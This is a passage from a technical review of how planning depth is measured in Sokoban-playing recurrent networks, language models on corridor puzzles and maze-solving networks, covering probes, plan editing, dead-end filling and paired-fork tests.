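More time to think doesn't always help. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried levels from collections made for human players, many larger than the training levels. The network solved one of these levels with up to 16 idle steps but failed it with 32 or more. Another level needed at least 32, and a third needed 128.

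Even without idle steps, the network often delays its first push. It walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to where it started, although it loses points for every step. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves, and giving the network six idle steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced individual circles with the same number of idle steps, the network then followed its original route for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem mainly to give the network more time to compute.

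A tester who reports a Sokoban horizon should therefore also report the computation behind it, including the number of layers per move, the number of idle steps and the limit on moves, which was 120 in these experiments. The tester should also count the moves the network makes before its first push, because the network can use them as extra computing time. If a network fails with no idle steps, the failure sets an upper bound on its horizon only for that amount of computation.

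### The plans inside

Bush and colleagues trained small probes on the numbers that a DRC(3,3) stores for each square. The probes predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Across the board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Over five idle steps, these routes became steadily better predictions of what the network went on to do. The routes appeared early in training, around the time the network began to benefit from idle steps.

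To test whether the plans affect the network's moves, Bush and colleagues edited the network's stored numbers as it played hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. They marked the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels when the edit concerned the player's walk and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box, depending on the layer edited.

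Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar edits on hard Boxoban levels. They could send a box in a chosen direction 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5% of the time.

Their probe also predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. This doesn't mean the horizon is 50 steps, because a box with only one sensible route to a target will probably take it whatever happens earlier. Its late moves can therefore be easy to predict even if they have no influence on the first push. A probe of the network without memory, which plans from scratch at every move, also predicted box moves 50 steps ahead, with about 80% accuracy.

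Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how DRC(3,3) builds its plans:

1. Short pieces of route appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Each run through the layers extends these pieces by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Where a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens it, which lets another route take over.
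4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In one level, they forced the signal at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through it. This is good evidence of lookahead, because an obstacle further along a route normally changes the choice at an earlier fork. When they erased what the route-storing parts of the network's memory had carried over from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the rest of the memory lowered it by 10.5%, though that part is also smaller.

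The 2024 paper found no sign that the network assigns a value to each complete plan and picks the best, and it concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in that sense. The later findings are compatible with this, since the routes compete square by square.

This mechanism may also explain why extra time prevents greedy mistakes. The network needs fewer runs through its layers to connect a box to a target by a short route than by a long one. Without extra time, it may therefore start pushing before the routes of the other boxes have grown far enough to reveal a conflict.

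Extra time to think does not fix every failure. Taufeeque and colleagues built levels with a single long zigzag route, which are easy to understand but take many moves. The network solved them at every size up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however many idle steps it had. In the later paper, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25×25. A factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. The signal had apparently been too weak to sustain a long route. A tester could easily have mistaken the failure at 16×16 for the limit of what the network had learned to plan.

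### Long corridors for language models

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on Sokoban levels with almost no choices. Each level is a corridor one square wide and between 5 and 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box between them. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B had to give the complete list of moves and could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. Accuracy declined on solutions longer than about 25 moves, and the models usually failed on the longest corridors.

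A corridor level requires hardly any forward planning, the ability that the abstract suggests is fundamentally limited. The player has only one legal move at the start. Later, the only alternative to moving forward is stepping back, which wastes time but never makes the level unsolvable. A chain of any length has a lookahead of 1 by the graph measure described earlier. The solution repeats one direction, so the model has to count the squares and write the right number of moves.

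Counting matters even more because SokoBench accepts only the exact list of moves. In the game, pushing a box that is already against a wall does nothing, so a model could solve every left-to-right corridor by answering with 100 moves to the right, but SokoBench would mark those answers wrong.

Monti and colleagues also identify counting as the main cause. They suggest that a small chance of miscounting at each step compounds over a long corridor. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and Rubik's Cube, where illegal moves become more frequent as solutions get longer.

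The best evidence against a short horizon comes from an experiment in which GPT-5-mini could use an exact planning program. The model only had to describe the corridor in a formal language, and the program worked out the moves. Accuracy still improved only modestly, though just seven descriptions had syntax errors. In many failures, the program correctly solved the corridor the model had described, but the solution had too few moves for the real corridor. The program did all the looking ahead, so the model's horizon can't have caused these failures.

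### Why one model scores 13% and another 78%

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested more models on corridors of length 90 to 100. They also tested each model in a system that translates the level for a planning program and repairs faulty translations. The table gives success rates in per cent. The 13% is their average of SokoBench's results.

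| Model | Alone | With a planning program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76 | 68 |

These scores are compatible with SokoBench's finding that models have trouble beyond 25 to 30 moves. If mistakes compound at a constant rate, as in the formula given earlier, a success rate of 13% over about 95 moves means GPT-5-mini gets each move right 97.9% of the time. At that rate, its success rate would fall below 50% after about 32 moves, close to the range SokoBench reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a success rate of 78%, would get each move right 99.7% of the time and fall below 50% only after about 265 moves.

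A drop in the error rate from about 2% to 0.3% per move is therefore enough to explain the difference, even if neither model looks further ahead than the other. The limit of 25 to 30 moves applies to the models Monti and colleagues tested, not to language models in general.

The calculation is only approximate. GPT-5-mini did unusually well on corridors of about 50 squares, which a constant error rate can't explain. Monti and colleagues suspect memorisation. The two studies may also have scored answers differently. La Malfa and colleagues describe using GPT-5-mini to judge whether a plan matches the reference answer. If they did this for Sokoban too, GPT-5-mini, which often miscounts long corridors, could have accepted plans that exact matching would reject.

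The last column is further evidence that these scores don't measure lookahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 78% to 20% when it could rely on a program that searches perfectly, most likely because it also had to describe the level correctly.

### Newer models and boards with real choices

*Lost in the Grid* (2026) tested models from late 2026 on Sokoban, where a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The models saw the board again after every turn, so they had little to keep track of. Of 140 failed attempts by proprietary models, 131 ended with a push after which a solver could prove the level unsolvable.

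Losing count over a long solution can't explain most of those failures. Looking too few moves ahead could, but so could misreading the board, since the study also found a model reporting a free square where there was a wall or a box. The total doesn't show how far ahead the model needed to look to avoid each fatal push. A box pushed into a corner is stuck at once, whereas the two-box trap described at the start becomes apparent only at the next push. A tester could use the solver to sort the fatal pushes by this distance.

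Results on mazes suggest that the newest models are much better at carrying out long sequences of steps. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 hard mazes in April 2026. In October, the researchers gave 50 of these mazes to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The most common failure, with 14 to 21 cases per model, was a complete path to the goal that wasn't the shortest.

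A Sokoban test of search depth would keep the solution length fixed and vary how many pushes ahead a solver must look to prove that a tempting first push makes the level unsolvable. The tester would score only the network's first push and report how much computation the network had before making it. Corridors with equally long solutions could serve as a control, as unbranched chains do in graph tests.

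## Mazes and forked corridors

Most maze-solving networks receive a picture of the maze and mark the whole route at once, rather than moving through it. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) drew the walls in black, the start in red and the goal in green. Their networks label every position as on or off the shortest route, and a single wrong label counts as a failure.

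Each layer combines information from each point in the picture with information from the points immediately around it. Recurrent versions repeat the same block of layers many times, so a tester can give a trained network more time by adding repetitions, much as researchers gave the Sokoban networks idle steps.

To mark the right route through a maze, a network has to reject every wrong passage, including long dead ends. A simple local rule can produce the same route, so a correct answer is not strong evidence that the network looks far ahead.

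### Filling in dead ends

The rule is to fill any open square that has only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal, and to repeat this until nothing changes. In the maze below, # is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal. Each number gives the round in which the rule fills that square, and dots mark the squares that stay open.

```
S . . . .
# 4 # # .
# 3 # 1 .
# 2 # # .
# 1 # G .
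```

In the first round, the rule fills the bottom square of the long passage and the short stub on the right. The square above the bottom one then has only one open neighbour, so the rule fills it in the second round. After four rounds the whole passage is filled, and the remaining open squares form the nine-move route from S to G.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains why filling in dead ends works. Filling one never removes part of the route, and it can turn the neighbouring square into a new dead end. If the maze has no loops, repeating this eventually fills every square that isn't on the route.

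One square after the start, a solver can go right or down. It would have to follow the downward passage for four squares to find that it is closed. The filling rule doesn't compare the two passages or measure the distance to the goal, but the effect of the closed end moves up the passage by one square per round and determines what happens at the fork. A network that applies the rule for four rounds therefore has a horizon of at least four squares here.

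The rule fails when a maze has loops. If the square to the left of G were open, there would be a seven-move route down the passage and along the bottom as well as the nine-move route. Neither route contains a dead end, so the rule would leave both in place. A solver needs distances to choose the shorter one.

### From small mazes to large ones

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested them on 13×13 mazes. With 44 layers, a recurrent network solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, while a feed-forward network with separate weights in every layer solved 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of the larger mazes, and five extra repetitions raised that to more than 70%.

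Many more repetitions made such networks worse, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it:

- The network receives the picture of the maze again at every repetition, so it can't lose the puzzle along the way. They call this recall.
- Part of the training starts from a half-finished solution after a random number of repetitions. The network therefore learns to make progress from any stage, instead of learning steps that only work at a particular repetition.

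Bansal and colleagues still trained only on 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 repetitions. The resulting networks solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the second change they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. Of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, 74 were solved, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show solved 801×801 mazes, which took 20,000 repetitions.

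In another test, a network worked on one maze for 50 repetitions and then received the picture of a different maze. Networks with recall discarded the old route and solved the new maze.

These results suggest that the networks learned a general method and only need more time for larger mazes. But the test mazes differed from the training mazes only in size. None contained loops, and the start was always in a dead end.

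### Changing the structure of the maze

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied these two features as well as size. They tested the network of Bansal and colleagues and another group's network, whose training encouraged it to reach the same result from any starting state.

The results supported the claim about size. With 3,000 repetitions, Bansal and colleagues' network solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. The second network was nearly perfect up to about 59×59, but its accuracy declined on larger mazes.

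Accuracy on 9×9 mazes, the size used in training, fell from 100% to 72% for the first network and to 94% for the second when the start could have more than one open neighbour. Extra repetitions didn't help, and the share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes, so neither network had learned exactly that rule.

One possible explanation is that in training, the start always had only one open square next to it, and that square was on the route. A network could have learned to keep any open square beside the start, which would produce errors when there were several. This would fit the findings that mistakes were often at or next to the start and that accuracy fell as the start had more neighbours. It can't explain every failure, because some pictures lacked large parts of the route.

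Knutson and colleagues then added loops by opening each inner wall with a fixed probability. Accuracy fell quickly, and running the first network for more than 30 repetitions made no difference. Its output images kept the loops, as dead-end filling does. On 143,000 mazes with varying sizes and numbers of loops, all starting in a dead end, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when the answer was wrong.

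The network fails on small mazes with loops because its method doesn't compare the lengths of two open routes. A short horizon can't explain these failures, since the same network solves 99×99 mazes and so can use information from much further away than anything in a 9×9 maze.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops. Each maze has 16 inner walls that can be opened, so if each wall is opened with a probability of 1%, about one training maze in seven contains a loop. Even this small change greatly improved average accuracy across the test mazes. But as the training mazes gained more loops, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify. A tester who varied only maze size would conclude that the new training had reduced how far ahead the networks could look, although they had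 become better at choosing between routes.

### What later maze networks need

Loop-free mazes are very easy for a network. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, trained a model with only 18 adjustable numbers, in which each square responds to its eight neighbours. The model learned to fill in dead ends after 0.13 seconds of training on 1,000 solved mazes, then solved all 1,000 new mazes of 30×30 squares.

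A recurrent network with 27 million parameters averaged 40% on the same mazes over three training runs. Another design, trained three times with the same settings, solved 100%, 99.6% and 0%. Someone who tested only the third run could have blamed the architecture when the training had failed.

The 18-number model solved none of the mazes in Maze-Hard, a set of the same size with loops. Hoover and colleagues then added a hidden layer that spreads a signal outwards from the goal. The signal weakens with every step, so its strength at each square indicates the distance to the goal, and the model can use it to find the shorter route. With 11 more adjustable numbers, the model solved 999 of 1,000 mazes. The signal takes d + 1 updates to reach a square d steps from the goal, so how far away the goal can affect a choice still depends on how long the model runs.

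Maze-Hard accepts only one shortest route per maze, although the mazes that Hoover and colleagues checked each had at least 512. A network can therefore fail by choosing an equally short route, and its score also depends on the arbitrary choice of which route counts as correct. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, report 86.6% for their network with answers from one search algorithm and 94.7% with answers from another.

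Etcheverry and colleagues also built a network with about 10,000 parameters for loop-free mazes. Each square exchanges information only with the squares around it. The network explores many passages at once, then waves travel back from the dead ends and erase them. It solved every test maze of 59×59 and 201×201 squares, using 13,000 updates for the larger ones.

This design puts a firm upper limit on how far ahead the network can look. Information moves at most one square per update, so after n updates a square can only have been affected by squares within n steps of it on the grid. Running the network for more updates raises the limit.

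Maps on which both ways reach the goal test whether a network can compare routes. Razlighi and colleagues drew maps with ground that adds one, two or four points to a route when entered, but never gave their models these values. On 500 test maps, the route with the fewest points either crossed a strip of high-point ground or went around it. The image model chose correctly on 85.0% of them, against 50% for chance. Dead-end filling couldn't make this choice, because both routes reach the goal. But these maps differ in many ways at once, so the score doesn't show how distant a part of the map can be and still affect the first move.

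### One wall at a known distance

Razlighi and colleagues isolate that distance with maps that fork into two mirror-image corridors. A single wall k cells down one corridor determines the correct first move, and each map has a twin with the wall in the other corridor.

The first k − 1 cells of each corridor are the same in both maps of a pair, so no cue nearer than the wall indicates the correct side. A rule that uses only those cells, or one that always turns left, will choose the same side in both maps and be wrong in one of them. This is the maze version of swapping the far ends of two branches in a path-star graph.

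Razlighi and colleagues trained four copies of their video model on the same 40,000 maps for 2,500 steps. All four had to draw the correct first move. The first copy drew nothing more, the second also drew the next eight moves of the route, the third drew the next three, and the fourth drew seven moves that wandered off the route. The researchers then scored only the first move, on 320 new maps at each distance. The table gives the percentage of correct first moves for the first two copies.

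| Cells to the wall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move only | 99.4 | 92.8 | 57.8 | chance | chance | chance |
| First move and eight more | 99–100 | 99–100 | 99–100 | 99–100 | 99.1 | 91.6 |

At three cells, the copy trained on first moves alone got 185 of 320 maps right. Guessing would get 160 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The copy's horizon is therefore two cells if the tester requires 90% accuracy, or three if a weak effect is enough.

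This upper bound avoids most of the problems that affect the chess and Sokoban tests. The model can read the maps and draw a legal move, since it almost never fails when the wall is one cell away. A map with the wall five cells away has the same corridors and two options. The score covers a single move, so errors can't build up. The model also receives the whole map at once, including the distant wall.

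Drawing more moves extended the horizon only when those moves followed the route. Three further route moves helped with walls up to three cells away. The seven wandering moves also helped at three cells, but not at five or more.

The copy that drew eight route moves could take into account walls beyond the end of its drawing. Its accuracy was 96% with the wall at 10 cells, 87% at 14 and 71% at 16. It fell much more gradually than the other copy's accuracy, which dropped between two and three cells.

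### More examples or more training

A map with a drawn route contains several correct decisions, while a map with only the first move contains one, so the extra decisions alone might explain the longer horizon. To check this, Razlighi and colleagues trained another model on every position along the same routes, treating each position as a separate example with one move to draw. They also trained the first-move model for longer on the original maps.

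| Training | Steps | 3 to 8 cells (%) | 12 cells (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move only | 2,500 | 54.2 | chance |
| First move only | 5,000 | 84.7 | 70.9 |
| First move only | 20,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Each route position separately | 2,500 | 53.4 | – |
| Each route position separately | 20,000 | 94.2 | 70.0 |
| First move and eight more | 2,500 | 99.7 | 91.6 |

After 2,500 training steps, the separate examples hadn't helped. Only one in eight showed the fork itself, and the model scored 43.1% with the wall two cells away. After 20,000 steps, it had seen each fork as often as the original first-move model had after 2,500, and it did far better. So practice at positions further along the route helped at the fork, but it took eight times as much training.

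After 2,500 training steps, the first-move model had a real cutoff, since walls five or more cells away had no detectable effect on its success. Doubling the steps moved the cutoff well beyond three cells, and eight times the steps removed it over the whole tested range. The architecture, maps and answers never changed, so the original cutoff applied only to the earlier stage of training.

According to Razlighi and colleagues, drawing the route helps because each drawn move depends on nearby parts of the map, so the model can learn a long connection as a chain of short ones. Frydenlund similarly argues that a network learns long traces on path-star graphs more easily if its training also requires short ones.

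Alternatively, the model may use the drawn route as a kind of written reasoning, since it produces the first move and the later moves together and the later ones could influence the first. The 20,000-step result shows that a model can solve these forks without drawing the route. In a chess test, replacing the opponent's drawn reply changed the first move in only 0.8% of puzzles. Both results favour the explanation that drawing the route helps during training, although the mechanism in corridors could differ from the one in chess.

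### Queens and corners

Razlighi and colleagues found a similar cutoff in a puzzle without corridors. The task is to place queens on a board so that none attacks another. In each test position, the next row had two possible squares. One allowed a complete solution, while the other led to a dead end after zero, one or two more queens. The researchers paired each board with its mirror image, so choosing without looking ahead would be right half the time.

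An image model trained only on the next queen was right 71.7% of the time when the dead end was immediate, 62.3% when it was one queen further away and 48.5% when it was two. The model was often wrong even at the shortest distance, so this cutoff is less sharp than the one in the corridors. Training on all the missing queens raised the three scores to 90.4%, 80.2% and 58.7%, so training on the continuation extended the cutoff here as it did in the corridors.

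The last test used forks whose corridors met at a right angle, a layout absent from training. Razlighi and colleagues had trained two classifiers, which choose a move from a fixed list instead of drawing it, on the original maps. After one pass through the maps, the classifiers responded only to walls one or two cells away. After twelve passes, they solved every fork of the original shape. On the right-angled forks, one classifier scored 58.0% and the other 49.5%, and both often moved into a wall by choosing the direction that the training layout had favoured. The video model that had learned to draw the route scored 94.0%.

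The classifiers' perfect scores on the original forks still support a lower bound of twelve cells for that layout, because only the position of the wall distinguishes the twins. But the classifiers probably learned where in the picture to check for a wall, and which way to move in each case, without learning to follow a corridor. Razlighi and colleagues report no right-angle score for the video model that learned from first moves alone, so its twelve-cell horizon after longer training might also hold only for the original layout.
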